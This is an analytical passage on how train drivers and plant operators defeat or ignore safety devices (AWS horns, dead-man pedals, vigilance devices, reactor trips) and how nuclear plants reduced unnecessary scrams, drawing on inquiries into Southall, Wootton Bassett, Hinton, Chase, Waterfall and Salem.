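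Speeding up after a horn is usually legitimate, for example when the signal changes to green after the train has crossed the magnet. But a driver who often does so is unlikely to learn to treat the horn as an order to slow down. The sample covers one driver on one day, so it illustrates the habit but can't show how common it is.

According to McLeod and colleagues, the most common cause of passing a red signal between 1996 and 2002 was a driver's failure to respond to the caution signal before it. In these cases the driver cancelled the horn correctly but misread the situation and did not brake. The incident records don't distinguish drivers who pressed the button without thinking from those who noticed the horn but took it for a warning about something else.

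Cancelling AWS warnings by reflex differs from most of the behaviour in the false-alarm experiments, where people left doubtful alarms unanswered. Train drivers can't do that, because the train would stop. They answer every horn, so someone who checked the data recorder for missed warnings would find nothing wrong. A more accurate sensor would not reduce the number of horns either, because most of them are correct and the signals really are yellow.

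Like the air traffic controllers, a train driver usually doesn't depend on the warning, because he has seen the signal before the horn sounds. AWS is there for when he hasn't, because he is tired or distracted, but that is also when he is most likely to press the button by habit. A driver who takes in 99 horns out of 100 might therefore still miss a large share of the few that matter.

### One horn for too many things

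The AWS horn has also come to warn drivers of permanent, temporary and emergency speed limits and of some level crossings. RSSB wanted to know whether AWS could also safely give drivers advance warning of signals that trains had repeatedly passed at red.

More than three-quarters of the drivers in the survey had encountered an unexpected magnet, and 16 percent had been confused about what a warning meant. About a third of the places where this confusion arose involved speed limits, crossings or other extra uses. These uses also accounted for about 20 percent of the reasons drivers gave for cancelling warnings automatically. Other reasons included the large number of warnings and long runs past caution signals.

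To find out how such mistakes arise, McLeod and colleagues drew up 20 scenarios, mainly from discussions with drivers. In one, a horn warns that the speed limit is about to drop from 90 mph. Trains accelerate so slowly on this stretch that none ever reaches 90, so drivers learn that they don't need to slow down for this horn. One day the signal just before this warning is yellow, and the next signal is red. The driver hears two horns and the sunflower stays yellow and black, but he may attribute both horns to the speed limit he always ignores.

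For each scenario, the researchers counted how many of 18 risk factors were present, such as distraction, time pressure or a warning that needs no action. They assumed that more factors meant more risk, but did not estimate how often drivers would make mistakes. From these counts they concluded that the extra uses of AWS should be assumed to have made drivers less reliable.

The drivers disagreed, telling the researchers that they would consider the railway less safe if AWS covered only signals. Both views could be right, because a horn can prevent speeding at one place and make drivers less attentive at the next signal. The researchers did not measure which effect was larger.

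McLeod and colleagues suggest removing horns that require no action. In the 90 mph example, the railway could lower the first speed limit to one that trains can reach, which would remove both the drop in the limit and the warning.

### The faulty button at Southall

On 19 September 1997 a Great Western express from Swansea to London passed two caution signals and then a red one, and hit a freight train crossing its path at Southall. Seven people died. The AWS in the express's cab was isolated, so no horn had sounded.

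John Uff, a barrister and engineer, led the public inquiry. *The Southall Rail Accident Inquiry Report*, published in 2000, traced the AWS fault to contamination inside the reset switch behind the cancelling button. The switch failed intermittently. When it did, the horn sounded as it should, but pressing the button did not cancel the warning and the brakes came on. This is a false trip that a driver can't prevent by paying attention.

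The depot checked the equipment with a test magnet and found nothing wrong. Intermittent faults often pass such tests, so a driver who reports a fault may be right even when the fitter finds none. If the switch failed on one press in 20, a fitter who tried it three times would have only a 14 percent chance of seeing it fail, and would need 59 tries for a 95 percent chance. At the same failure rate, a driver who heard 60 horns in a day would average three unwanted brake applications.

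The driver then isolated the system, which was a permitted way to deal with a defective unit. The isolation control was in the cab because a crew must be able to move a train whose brakes keep coming on. The railway relied on its rules to limit how far the train could then run.

The rule book required the operator to take such a train out of service only at the first suitable place where this could happen "without causing delay or cancellation". On a busy railway, withdrawing a train almost always delays or cancels something, so the rule rarely required it. In the simple incentive model, withdrawing the train caused immediate disruption, while keeping it in service broke no rule and brought no penalty.

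The train ran to Swansea and back. An express of this type has a driving cab at each end and normally reverses at Swansea without turning round, so the cab with the working AWS led on the way out and the cab with the isolated AWS led on the way back. Staff could have kept the train in service with its protection intact by turning it so that the cab with the working AWS led towards London, but nobody arranged this.

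The inquiry accepted that a driver had tried repeatedly to report the fault to control, the office that manages the company's trains during the day, but he did not tell the signaller. A common version of the story says he simply failed to report it. Control could have arranged to turn or replace the train, and the signaller could have avoided sending another train across its path, if the rules and the traffic allowed. The failure to act was therefore organisational as well as a result of one person's reporting.

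The express also carried a stronger system, Automatic Train Protection (ATP), which calculates a safe speed from the signals ahead and brakes the train if the driver exceeds it. The driver can't cancel the braking with a button. ATP would have stopped the train before the junction, but it was switched off. It was still a pilot scheme at Great Western, the equipment had been unreliable, and too few drivers had current training. The rules allowed trains to run without ATP, and nobody insisted on using it when AWS was out of action.

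A working AWS would have sounded its horn before both caution signals, and this would very likely have given the driver a better chance of stopping. At Watford 13 months earlier, however, the driver had cancelled two horns and still not braked in time. Southall is strong evidence that running without a warning is dangerous, but we can't learn from it how often a horn brings back a driver's attention.

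### Two failures that need different remedies

A rough calculation can compare the effects of isolating AWS and cancelling its horn by habit. If drivers overlook one caution signal in 1,000, and the horn alerts them nine times out of ten when they attend to it, they would miss one caution signal in 10,000. With AWS isolated, they would miss ten in 10,000. If AWS works but drivers cancel half of their horns by habit, they would miss 5.5 in 10,000.

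Cancelling the AWS horn by habit adds less risk on any one train than isolating the system does, but the habit can affect every train in the country. In an invented example, if one train in 1,000 runs with AWS isolated, the national average risk rises by less than 1 percent. If all drivers cancel half of their horns by habit, it rises more than fivefold. The effect of habit would be even larger if drivers who overlook a signal are especially likely to cancel by habit, which they may be.

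An operator can deal with isolation by repairing AWS units sooner, testing them properly and keeping trains with defective ones out of service. After Southall, the railway tightened its rules on isolated equipment and introduced better AWS test equipment, which addressed the failures in that case. These measures don't change how a driver responds to the warning horn when the equipment works.

The rules on defective on-train equipment have continued to change. RSSB's *Preparation and movement of trains*, a module of the railway's rule book, sets out how drivers, guards, signallers and the staff who prepare trains must deal with such defects. RSSB revised the module in 2018 after a review of the contingency arrangements, and a later issue changed the instructions on AWS. A contingency plan settles in advance where a train can be turned or withdrawn, so that the driver and control office don't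 have to decide this while passengers wait.

The important change for drivers who cancel warnings by habit was the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which the railway fitted widely in the years after Southall. Track equipment at a TPWS signal brakes a train that passes it at red, and sensors before the signal brake a train that approaches a red too fast. TPWS is simpler than ATP because it checks speed only at particular points.

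TPWS requires nothing from a driver who is obeying the signals. It makes no sound at a yellow signal and doesn't make him press a button every mile, so he can't get into the habit of cancelling it. McLeod and colleagues suggest using TPWS instead of AWS at permanent speed limits for the same reason, since it would act only on speeding trains.

A driver can still misinterpret a stop made by TPWS. In another of the 20 scenarios, a driver passes a red signal and TPWS stops the train. He doesn't notice the TPWS light, assumes that AWS has braked the train by mistake, resets the equipment and sets off again, towards whatever the signal was protecting. The crew at the Rotterdam refinery also mistook a justified trip for a false one. A driver would more easily make this mistake if AWS had a history of false braking, but the scenario is hypothetical and the researchers give no count of real cases.

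### Wootton Bassett and the shared valve

On 7 March 2015 a steam-hauled charter train passed a red signal near Wootton Bassett, in Wiltshire, and stopped across a junction. A passenger train from Swansea had cleared the junction only about 44 seconds before the steam train reached the signal. Nobody was hurt. The locomotive, Tangmere, dated from 1947, but its restorers had fitted it with AWS and TPWS. The signal had a version of TPWS with two speed sensors on the approach.

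TPWS could not brake the train because the crew had isolated AWS. On Tangmere a single control unit serves both systems. To apply the brakes for either of them, it cuts the current to a valve, which then lets air out of the brake pipe. The crew can intervene with either of two taps behind the driver's seat:

- Closing the shut-down cock switches off the control unit and its lights and sounds. It also cuts the current to the valve, so the brakes come on.
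- Opening the isolating cock feeds air into the valve and locks it, so that the brakes stay off even if the control unit cuts the current.

The shut-down cock is fail-safe, because a crew can't use it to run without protection. The isolating cock stops both systems from applying the brakes. Its legitimate purpose is to keep the brake pipe working in certain circumstances, but its name gives a crew no reminder that it also disables TPWS.

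The incident began when AWS braked the train at a temporary speed limit. The rules required the driver to stop and contact the signaller, but the crew opened the isolating cock to override the brake application. RAIB found that this had almost certainly become accepted practice among some crews on the locomotive. They were anxious to avoid delays, and the AWS warnings were not always apparent to them, so they could fail to cancel a horn and trigger the brakes.

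The temporary limit was 85 mph, but this train was limited to 75 mph, so the horn warned the driver to slow down for a limit he could not legally reach. If he had kept to 75 mph, the brake application was in effect a false trip, even though every part of AWS was working. RAIB also found that the speed restriction was based on incorrect information and did not meet the relevant standards.

The sign for the restriction stood just before a signal that was showing yellow. The driver missed the signal because activity in the cab had distracted him, and possibly also because his workload was higher than usual. He received an AWS warning but misunderstood it. RAIB thinks the distraction may explain this, and that a wrongly placed speed sign may have contributed. The next signal, about 2,000 metres (or a minute at 75 mph) further on, was the red one, and he saw it too late to stop before it.

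Both failures occurred within a few minutes, and each made the other more dangerous. The driver misread a warning, as drivers had in many earlier incidents, and TPWS was meant to protect the train from that mistake. But the crew had already disabled its ability to apply the brakes because of a different warning. Anyone who calculated the risk as if AWS and TPWS were independent would have missed the valve they shared.

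The isolating cock was within reach of the driver's seat and easy to open, and using it avoided a stop of at least a minute and a call to the signaller. Few people outside the cab could have noticed. West Coast Railways, which operated the train, had either not adopted the measures meant to prevent misuse of the cock or not carried them out effectively, and RAIB judged the company's safety culture to be weak.

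Two of RAIB's five recommendations relate directly to these incentives. It asked West Coast Railways to improve its maintenance of data recorders, which can let someone outside the cab detect a misused isolation. It also asked Network Rail, which owns the track, to change how it designs and sets up temporary speed restrictions, which could reduce the confusing warnings that lead crews to use the isolating cock.

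## Dead-man pedals and vigilance devices on trains

A dead-man switch requires a sign of attention throughout the journey, whereas the Automatic Warning System requires a response only near a signal or another hazard. Railways have used dead-man switches for about a century, mainly to stop a train whose driver has collapsed. They have a longer record than any other industry of how people treat a machine that stops unless someone keeps it going.

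### From a held pedal to a timed prompt

The simplest dead-man switch is a pedal or a sprung handle that the driver holds in position. On Canadian National (CN) locomotives in the 1980s, the driver (called the engineer in North America) had to keep a pedal pressed to the floor whenever the locomotive's brakes were off. If the pedal rose, a whistle sounded, and six seconds later the train braked. The delay gave an engineer who had only shifted his foot time to put it back.

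A vigilance device requires the driver to take a new action at intervals. According to the New South Wales Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, a report on a 2003 train accident there, the device usually waits, shows a warning light, sounds a warning, and then applies the brakes if the driver still hasn't responded. In a task-linked version, the wait starts again whenever the driver uses an ordinary control, so a busy driver seldom sees the light. In the 1980s Amtrak, the American passenger railway, had a variant with a seat sensor that detected the engineer's movements, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Rear-End Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94, the Colonial* (1988).

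| Device | What the driver has to do | Time without a response before the brakes come on |
|---|---|---|
| CN's pedal | Keep it pressed down | 6 seconds |
| Amtrak's seat sensor | Move | At least 32 seconds |
| CN's task-linked device | Use one of six controls or press a button | 43 to 150 seconds, depending on speed |

At 60 mph a train travels about 160 metres in six seconds and more than a kilometre in 43. A designer can shorten the wait, but alert drivers then get more prompts, each of which is a small false alarm.

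### Hinton: a weight on the pedal

On 8 February 1986 a CN freight train passed a stop signal near Hinton, Alberta, ran onto a single-track section and hit a passenger train, killing 23 people. *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* (Foisy, 1986) found that the signals had worked and that neither train had a mechanical failure that could have contributed. The freight crew were short of sleep, and the engineer had slept at most three and a half hours before taking over the train.

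The leading locomotive had only a dead-man pedal, and engineers routinely disabled these pedals by putting a weight on them. Many railway workers told the commission about the practice. Weighting the pedal relieved the discomfort of holding a foot in one position for hours, but some engineers left the weight on for whole trips, which the commission thought went beyond temporary relief. They took it off when a supervisor rode with them.

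Engineers could also disconnect the pedal by turning a valve, which normally had a seal on it. In 1985 government inspectors checked the pedals of 5,341 locomotives and found 750 (14 percent) out of action. In 524 cases the seal was broken or missing. The inspectors probably missed many of the weights, since an engineer could remove one before the inspectors climbed aboard.

Crews who were caught faced few consequences. By the end of June 1986, the inspectors' agency still had not raised these findings with the railways' operating managers. A senior CN vice-president testified that he had known about the problem for years and that the company had tried reducing the pedal's tension and supervising crews more strictly.

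No one knows whether the engineer at Hinton had weighted his pedal. Colleagues who had ridden with him said they didn't know his habits. The commission thought it possible that he had, partly because the train had apparently run out of control for so long without braking. It also could not rule out a heart attack or a stroke. Even a working pedal would have stopped the train only if his foot had come off it in time.

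Foisy blamed the collision on the crew's lack of alertness, their failure to follow the rules, and CN's failure to fit a better device to the leading locomotive. The pedal was one of seven safeguards that could have prevented the collision. Another was the conductor at the back of the train, who should have applied the emergency brake when he could not reach the engineer by radio.

The train's second locomotive had a better device, CN's task-linked control. The commission saw a strong possibility that it would have prevented the collision if that locomotive had been in front. CN had put the other locomotive in front because its cab was more comfortable, under an understanding with the engineers' union. The company had begun installing the new controls in 1978 and had fitted 459 of its roughly 1,800 locomotives by 1985. At that pace, fitting the rest would have taken about two more decades.

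### Chase: tape over the whistle

On 4 January 1987, three coupled locomotives belonging to the freight railway Conrail ran past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak train travelling at more than 120 mph. The collision killed 16 people. The leading Conrail locomotive had a dead-man pedal and a cab display that repeated the trackside signals. When the display changed to a more restrictive signal, a shrill whistle sounded unless the engineer pressed and released a second pedal, but the whistle was not connected to the brakes.

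Investigators found the whistle wrapped so tightly in duct tape that they could not hear it over the idling engine of a neighbouring locomotive. Without the tape, it reached about 100 decibels. Someone had also disconnected the dead-man pedal.

Sorkin used this collision as an example of a crew silencing an alarm, but the NTSB never established who applied the tape. The crew could have done it in a few minutes, but the last recorded test of the locomotive's cab signals was 19 days before the accident, so the tape may have been there before they arrived.

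The engineer may have disconnected the pedal by mistake. He said he had found the cab signals switched off and had switched them back on, but investigators found the valve for the cab signals still sealed in the "on" position. The NTSB thought he might have turned the wrong valve, disconnecting the pedal when he meant to restore the cab signals.

After the accident, federal inspectors reportedly found six to eight more taped whistles on Conrail locomotives, and a manager recalled six to ten cases in which someone had removed the whistle. Conrail had 1,300 locomotives with this equipment. We don't know how many the inspectors examined, so we can't estimate what share had a muted whistle.

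The NTSB named as probable causes the engineer's impairment from marijuana and the failure of the federal regulator, Amtrak and Conrail to require or use automatic backup devices on all trains on the line. It listed the muted whistle as a contributing factor, along with the brakeman's failure to watch the signals, the crew's failure to test the equipment and weak federal oversight. It did not list the disconnected pedal. The engineer was conscious, so he would probably have kept his foot on it.

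A task-linked vigilance device might not have helped either. The engineer missed the signals, but the locomotive's recorder shows that he kept adjusting the throttle to hold his speed, and the device would have counted each adjustment as a sign of attention.

A muted whistle can be worse than none, because a driver who doesn't know it is muted may rely on it. The NTSB raised this possibility at Chase, and a similar accident had already happened in Wyoming in 1979. A brakeman there muffled the whistle with a rag before another crew took over the locomotive. The new crew went past a restrictive signal and hit a train, killing two people. The railway later changed its equipment so that the brakes would come on if an engineer failed to acknowledge a signal, even with the whistle muffled.

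### Waterfall: a pedal held down by an unconscious driver

On 31 January 2003 a suburban train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, and accelerated at full power. It entered a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h and overturned, killing the driver and six passengers. According to Research Data Australia, the official inquiry found that the driver had gone into cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs had kept the dead-man pedal in position after he collapsed.

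The driver weighed about 118 kg. Investigators asked three police officers of the same height and weight to feign unconsciousness in a simulator to test whether a limp body could hold the pedal, and repeated some of the tests on a moving train. The weight of the legs alone could hold the pedal when both feet were forward on it. One foot could also hold it if the volunteer sat with his legs crossed, as could a knee or shoe wedged under part of the cab.

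Measurements of the pedals on six trains help explain why. A driver had to press with 84 to 96 newtons to set the pedal, but it didn't release until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, equivalent to a weight of about 4 to 5.5 kg. A stiffer pedal would have detected a limp leg more reliably, but it would also have tired healthy drivers and given more of them a reason to wedge it.

Some were already doing so. Every cab carried a red flag, and drivers told investigators that colleagues jammed its stick between the desk and the pedal. The investigators examined 29 randomly chosen cars and found wear marks consistent with this practice in all of them. In eight, someone had stuck a gum-like substance in the foot well, apparently to stop the stick from slipping. The marks can't show how many drivers did this or how often, and maintenance workers may have made some of them by propping the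 pedal while they worked. If the inquiry was right about the driver's legs, wedging did not cause the accident.

An expert named Anderson testified that he had warned the railway about leg weight in 1992, 1994 and 1999 and had recommended a vigilance device (World Socialist Web Site, 2003). A railway committee rejected the proposal because it believed the train's motion would shake an unconscious driver's foot off the pedal. The ATSB, Australia's federal transport investigator, had also noted in an earlier accident report that the weight of a lower leg could sometimes keep a pedal at the right pressure.

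Routine tests could not have revealed the problem. Drivers checked the pedal's basic operation every day, and every 90 days a maintenance engineer pressed it until a light came on. Neither test showed whether the pedal would release under a slumped driver. In reliability theory, this was a dangerous failure that running the same tests more often would not have uncovered.

The device was more at fault here than at Hinton or Chase. Peter McInerney, who led the inquiry, named the pedal's failure as the main cause and the guard's inaction and poor monitoring of the driver's health as secondary causes, according to Railway Gazette. The guard, who was supposed to be the backup, didn't apply the emergency brake, because he lacked adequate training and because speeding was so common that a fast train was not a clear sign of trouble. The NSW Ministry of Transport likewise attributed the accident to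 simultaneous failures in medical standards, the dead-man system and training.

### Why drivers defeat a device that rarely stops them

In the simple incentive model, people defeat a device to avoid false trips. A dead-man pedal with a warning whistle need not cause many, because the driver has a few seconds to press it again. But holding the pedal down with a weight or a flagstick also spares him an effort that lasts the whole shift. More accurate sensors would not remove this incentive, but a device that took less physical effort to operate might.

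Train drivers also defeat the pedal differently from how refinery operators defeat trips. An operator who bypasses a trip disconnects it, which leaves a switch in the wrong position for an inspector to find. A driver who holds the pedal down with a flagstick leaves it connected but gives a false sign of attention. The pedal responds to force, whether from an alert driver, a stick or an unconscious man's legs. The value of any dead-man switch, including those proposed for AI chips, depends on how hard it is to fake the sign it relies on.

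A vigilance device is harder to fake because constant force does not satisfy it. The same was true of the whistle at Chase, which could be silenced only by releasing the pedal. Foisy thought CN's task-linked control was much harder to disable than the pedal, though the commission heard some evidence that crews could bypass it too.

The remaining weakness is that a driver can answer the prompt without thinking. Before the collision at Hinton, the freight train climbed at about 20 mph for an hour and 40 minutes, with the throttle fully open and almost nothing for the crew to do. Even at its longest interval, a task-linked device would have required about 47 button presses on that climb. The correct response is always to press the button, whatever is happening on the track, so the driver has little reason to look up first. Some British drivers cancel AWS warnings by habit, even though those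 warnings, unlike vigilance prompts, carry information about the line ahead. This is only indirect evidence that drivers would answer vigilance prompts the same way.

Linking the device to the driver's tasks means fewer needless prompts, but it makes little difference on monotonous stretches, where drivers are most likely to doze. The ATSB warned that vigilance devices might be less effective on busy city lines because of the dense traffic and the drivers' workload.

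Vigilance devices can also react too slowly. At Waterfall, about 68 seconds passed between the driver's last probable action and a signal near the crash site. A study for the inquiry concluded that the vigilance devices fitted to some other trains in the state would have braked this one in time. But the NSW Ministry of Transport noted that only task-linked devices that also adjust to speed can complete their cycle in under a minute, and that on another stretch of line a train might reach a dangerous speed sooner. It therefore advised against treating vigilance devices as a completely reliable substitute for the pedal, or even a completely reliable backup.

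Automatic train control, like the ATP equipment at Southall, monitors the train rather than the driver's attention, so it works whether the driver is asleep, distracted or dead. After Chase, the American regulator required it on all trains on that line by 1990. The Hinton commission wanted similar equipment on Canada's main lines by the end of 1989. Around the fortieth anniversary of the Hinton collision, Canadian regulators were still looking at options for automatic braking, according to Railway Supply's *Hinton rail disaster witness recalls the silence in 1986*.

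## How nuclear plants cut unplanned shutdowns

A nuclear reactor shuts down within seconds when control rods drop into its core and absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Sensors or operators can start this shutdown, which engineers call a scram. In 1980 a typical American reactor scrammed automatically about seven times a year. Now it does so roughly once every three or four years, and the automatic shutdown systems are still in service. Reactor owners mostly eliminated the causes of the scrams, whereas train drivers wedged their pedals and refinery crews used bypass switches.

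Many of these scrams were correct responses to real faults. If a pump fails and a reactor starts to lose its cooling water, the reactor should trip. Its owner may still call the scram unnecessary, because a better pump would have prevented it. The national scram counts combine false trips with genuine demands for a shutdown, whether avoidable or not.

### Four decades of scram counts

NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report from the industry's trade association, gives a median of 7.3 unplanned automatic scrams per reactor in 1980 and a median of zero in 1998, 1999 and 2000. By then at least half of all reactors were going a whole year without one. NEI also counts unplanned trips of both kinds, automatic and manual, across the country:

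| Year | 1988 | 1993 | 1998 | 2003 | 2008 | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned trips | 285 | 173 | 80 | 113 | 71 | 69 | 44 |

The number of reactors changed much less than this, so nearly all of the fall came from fewer trips per reactor. NEI's last figure is 48 trips in 2019. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a running count on a trade website, lists 779 trips since 2011, including 19 in the first part of 2026. Subtracting NEI's figures for 2011 to 2019 leaves about 44 a year from 2020 to 2025, or just under one for every two reactors.

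For automatic scrams alone, *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* gives 0.64 per reactor in 1999 and 0.29 in 2008.

The early figures are less certain. In 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, released figures that put the average at 6.5 scrams a year in 1983, up from 5.5 in 1980–82. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had set up to raise its own standards, objected that the 1983 figure included manual trips and start-up tests while the earlier one did not. INPO said automatic scrams had fallen when both periods were counted the same way. *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators* (Taylor, 1989) reproduces this complaint and later ones.

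NEI compares American nuclear plants with those in other countries using an index that combines 12 measures of safety and reliability. American plants score better, but the index doesn't show how their scram rate compares with the rest of the world's.

### Keeping the water level steady

*Analysis of Reactor Trips Originating in Balance of Plant Systems* (Stetson, Gallagher and colleagues, 1990) covers 1,405 trips from 1984 to 1988 that began outside the reactor, in equipment such as pumps and turbines. The feedwater system caused 40 percent of them and the turbine and generator about 30 percent. About 70 percent of the trips had a single cause, so fixing one part or one procedure would have prevented each of them.

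In most American reactors, hot water from the core passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. Feedwater pumps replace the water that boils away. If the level in a steam generator falls too low, the reactor trips because it may lose its way of removing heat. If the level rises too high, the turbine trips, and the reactor trips too unless it is running at low power.

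Keeping the level between these limits is hard because adding cold water at first makes the level drop. Thomas, Whaley and Federico (2012) explain in *Operational Challenges To Feedwater / Steam Generator Water Level Control* that the cold water cools and shrinks the boiling mixture already there. They compare this to a car that veers right before it turns left. An operator who adds more water when the level is falling will see it fall further before it recovers.

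The effect is strongest at low power, when the feedwater is coldest. Operators often controlled the flow by hand at low power, and some plants had a small valve for use below about 15 percent power. According to the NRC, many trips occurred when the operator switched from this valve to the main one, which was hard to position accurately.

Better training, procedures and displays helped, but the results still depended on the crew. The older controllers also had many parts in series, and the failure of any one could upset the plant. Owners then installed digital controllers that switch between the valves automatically, check sensors against each other and keep working when one part fails. With these controllers, the water level seldom gets near the trip limit, so the limit can stay unchanged.

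A plant can also reduce power instead of shutting down. Idaho National Laboratory suggests that when a feedwater pump fails, the control system could automatically lower the reactor's power to a level the remaining equipment can support.

### Wider margins and slower trips

Feedwater control contributed to nearly 40 percent of trips at Westinghouse-built reactors from 1979 to 1985. The reactors' owners also looked for ways to widen the margin between normal operation and the trip limits. Engineers set the low-water limit by calculating the lowest safe level and adding an allowance for instrument error. For example, if the lowest safe level is 10 percent of the scale and the allowance is 7 points, the reactor trips at 17 percent. If better instruments reduce the allowance to 3 points, engineers can lower the limit to 13 percent, and the reactor will still trip before the true level falls to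 10 percent.

Miranda, LaMuro and McHugh (1987), in *Steam Generator Low Water Level Protection System Modifications to Reduce Feedwater-Related Trips*, defended a proposal to delay the low-water trip when the reactor was producing little heat. They recommended a delay of about four minutes below about 10 percent power if several steam generators were low on water, and typically below 50 percent if only one was. Near full power, the reactor would trip at once or after a very short delay.

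The NRC asked what would happen if a feedwater pipe broke during the delay. It also asked about cores in which warmer water can speed up the reaction, so that power might rise while the trip was delayed. The engineers answered with accident calculations. Any plant that wanted the delay would have to show that those calculations applied to its own design or produce new ones.

### Safer ways to test

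In the Idaho National Laboratory study, the protection system itself was the second-largest source of trips, after feedwater faults. Technicians set off the great majority of these protection-system trips while maintaining or testing the equipment.

Many reactor trips use two-out-of-four voting, in which four separate channels measure the same thing and any two can scram the reactor. A technician can test one channel in either of two ways:

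- He can put it in the tripped state, which counts as one vote for a scram. A false signal from any of the other three channels then completes the pair.
- He can bypass it, which leaves three channels voting two-out-of-three. A single false signal no longer stops the reactor.

If the sensors from the earlier example fail independently, the first method would produce 0.3 false scrams per year of testing time and the second about 0.00016. With the first method, a technician who touches the wrong channel can also cause a scram. Bypassing a channel slightly weakens protection during the test, so the plant must ensure that nobody bypasses a second one at the same time.

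Testing less often also avoids scrams, but it lets hidden failures last longer. In the earlier example, with 15 percent of failures shared between sensors, moving from monthly to quarterly tests would triple the chance that a common cause had disabled them all, to about 0.0004. An owner who wants fewer tests therefore has to show that the added risk is small. Westinghouse owners studied test frequencies and how long equipment may stay out of service, and the NRC drew on that study in *Issue 115*.

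### Learning from each other's scrams

In 1985, according to *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants*, INPO found large differences in scram rates between plants of similar age and design. It sent teams to the plants with few scrams to see what they did differently, and compiled a list of more than 100 changes to equipment, training, testing and maintenance.

Companies with the same type of reactor also worked together. *Reducing boiling water reactor scram frequency* describes a committee that met to exchange experience. Owners of reactors designed by Babcock & Wilcox set targets in early 1986, after averaging 4.5 trips per plant the year before, compared with 4.3 for the industry. *Babcock and Wilcox Owners' Group program* reports that their average stayed below the industry's from 1986 on.

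The more aggressive programmes were apparently working, according to Stetson and colleagues. At 76 established reactors, trips that began outside the reactor fell from 4.4 to about 2.4 per year of operation between 1984 and 1988. There was no comparison group of plants without improvements, so nobody can say how much each measure contributed.

Some differences between plants were due to equipment. Electric motors drove the feedwater pumps at all nine plants with the fewest of these trips, while steam turbines drove them at five of the six plants with the most.

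### Salem and the breakers that stayed shut

A low scram count is good only if the reactor still scrams when it should. The best-known failure to scram happened at the Salem plant in New Jersey, before most of the reduction in scrams.

At Salem an electric current held the control rods up, and opening either of two circuit breakers would cut the current and drop the rods. On 25 February 1983 a valid trip signal reached the breakers on Unit 1 and neither opened, so the operators shut the reactor down by hand. Through the investigation that followed, the NRC learned that the breakers had also failed three days earlier. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, control-room displays and computer data had recorded the first failure, but the staff missed it and restarted the reactor with the breakers still broken. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine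 up to then.

The reactor was at low power both times and suffered no damage. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* calls this the first time an American commercial reactor failed to scram automatically on a valid signal.

The owner blamed poor maintenance of the breakers. *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*, published by What is Nuclear, adds that the mechanism meant to open them had worn and jammed in both. This was a common-cause failure. There had been a warning on 6 January, when the plant's other reactor tripped with half of its trip system out of action.

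The breakers at Salem had failed without anyone noticing, and a scram count can't reveal that kind of fault. Nobody had bypassed the trip, and there is no sign that false trips had led anyone to neglect it.

In July 1983 the NRC sent every plant a letter, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, about the reliability of trip systems and how managers looked after them. Salem's breakers were designed to open when a coil lost its current. Engineers added a second coil that opens them when it receives current, so that one jammed mechanism or broken wire would be less likely to defeat both. In 1984 the NRC adopted a rule on failures to scram. Lochbaum (2018), a critic of the industry, recounts in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* that regulators had raised the problem in the mid-1960s and that the industry had resisted for years.

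### Did fewer scrams mean weaker protection?

Every scram tests the breakers. When reactors scrammed seven times a year, a scram would have revealed a stuck breaker within about two months on average, provided someone checked the records afterwards. A plant that scrams once every two years depends almost entirely on scheduled tests to find one.

Fewer scrams also provide less evidence of whether the trip system works. NEI's yearly counts from 1988 to 2019 total 3,427 trips. Even if the system had worked every time, a statistician could say with 95 percent confidence only that it fails less than about once in 1,100 trips. At the recent rate, another 3,427 trips would take nearly 80 years. Engineers can calculate a much smaller probability from the failure rates of the parts, but after Salem the NRC acknowledged substantial uncertainties in such calculations.

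The evidence is better for the rest of the plant. A scram changes a reactor's state suddenly, and pumps and valves must then remove the heat that the fuel keeps producing. Stetson and colleagues looked at 35 events from 1984 to 1986, each with an estimated chance of severe core damage of at least one in 10,000. Faults outside the reactor started 23 of them. Preventing such faults therefore leaves fewer occasions for something else to go wrong.

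NEI, which represents the industry, used the NRC's own risk models and data to estimate the benefit. It ran the models for six types of reactor, first with data from before the improvements and then with current data. The estimated frequency of core damage fell by a factor of 4.3 on average. Part of that drop was inevitable, because fewer disturbances lower the estimated risk in these models whether or not the protection still works. The effect of changes in the equipment data alone is stronger evidence. They reduced the estimate by a factor of 1.9, even after allowing for slightly more time out of service for tests and maintenance.

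NEI also reports that 93 to 98 percent of reactors met their availability targets for three standby safety systems each year from 2004 to 2018. If owners had reduced scrams by neglecting or disabling safety equipment, these figures should have fallen. Protection probably did not weaken, though the evidence is stronger for the systems that cool a reactor after a scram than for the breakers that start one.

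### The trouble with counting manual scrams

The NRC compares reactors by the number of unplanned scrams, automatic and manual, per 7,000 hours with the chain reaction running, about a year's operation. A reactor with two scrams in 8,000 hours scores 2 × 7,000 / 8,000, or 1.75. The NRC set a threshold that about 95 percent of reactors would not have exceeded in 1997 and 1998. The operator of a reactor that exceeds it can expect additional inspections.

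Operators who see trouble developing are supposed to scram the reactor by hand if they think it necessary, but they may hesitate if every manual scram counts against the plant. Zack Pate, INPO's president, warned the NRC about this in 1985 and kept warning it. In 1989 he wrote that 37 of 61 recent NRC assessments had mentioned automatic scrams, often implying that a plant should have fewer. He compared this to an aviation regulator pressing pilots to take off. INPO did not publish figures for manual scrams.

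Pate mentioned several events since early 1988 in which operators had been slow to scram, but admitted that he couldn't trace the delays to NRC pressure. His best evidence came from a plant where the NRC had pressed for a smaller repair backlog, another indicator, and staff had become reluctant to report defects. Taylor, who then ran the NRC's staff, denied that they were widely misusing the indicators but promised clearer guidance.

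The argument returned in 2000, when the NRC began a new oversight system that again counted manual scrams. According to NRC (2002), the industry proposed counting "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead, and a group of plants tried this for six months. In the trial, both indicators counted the same eight scrams. But NRC staff also reviewed the 92 scrams of 2000 and judged that the new indicator would probably have missed 13. They saw no reason why operators would worry less about a scram being counted under the new name, and the NRC kept the old indicator.

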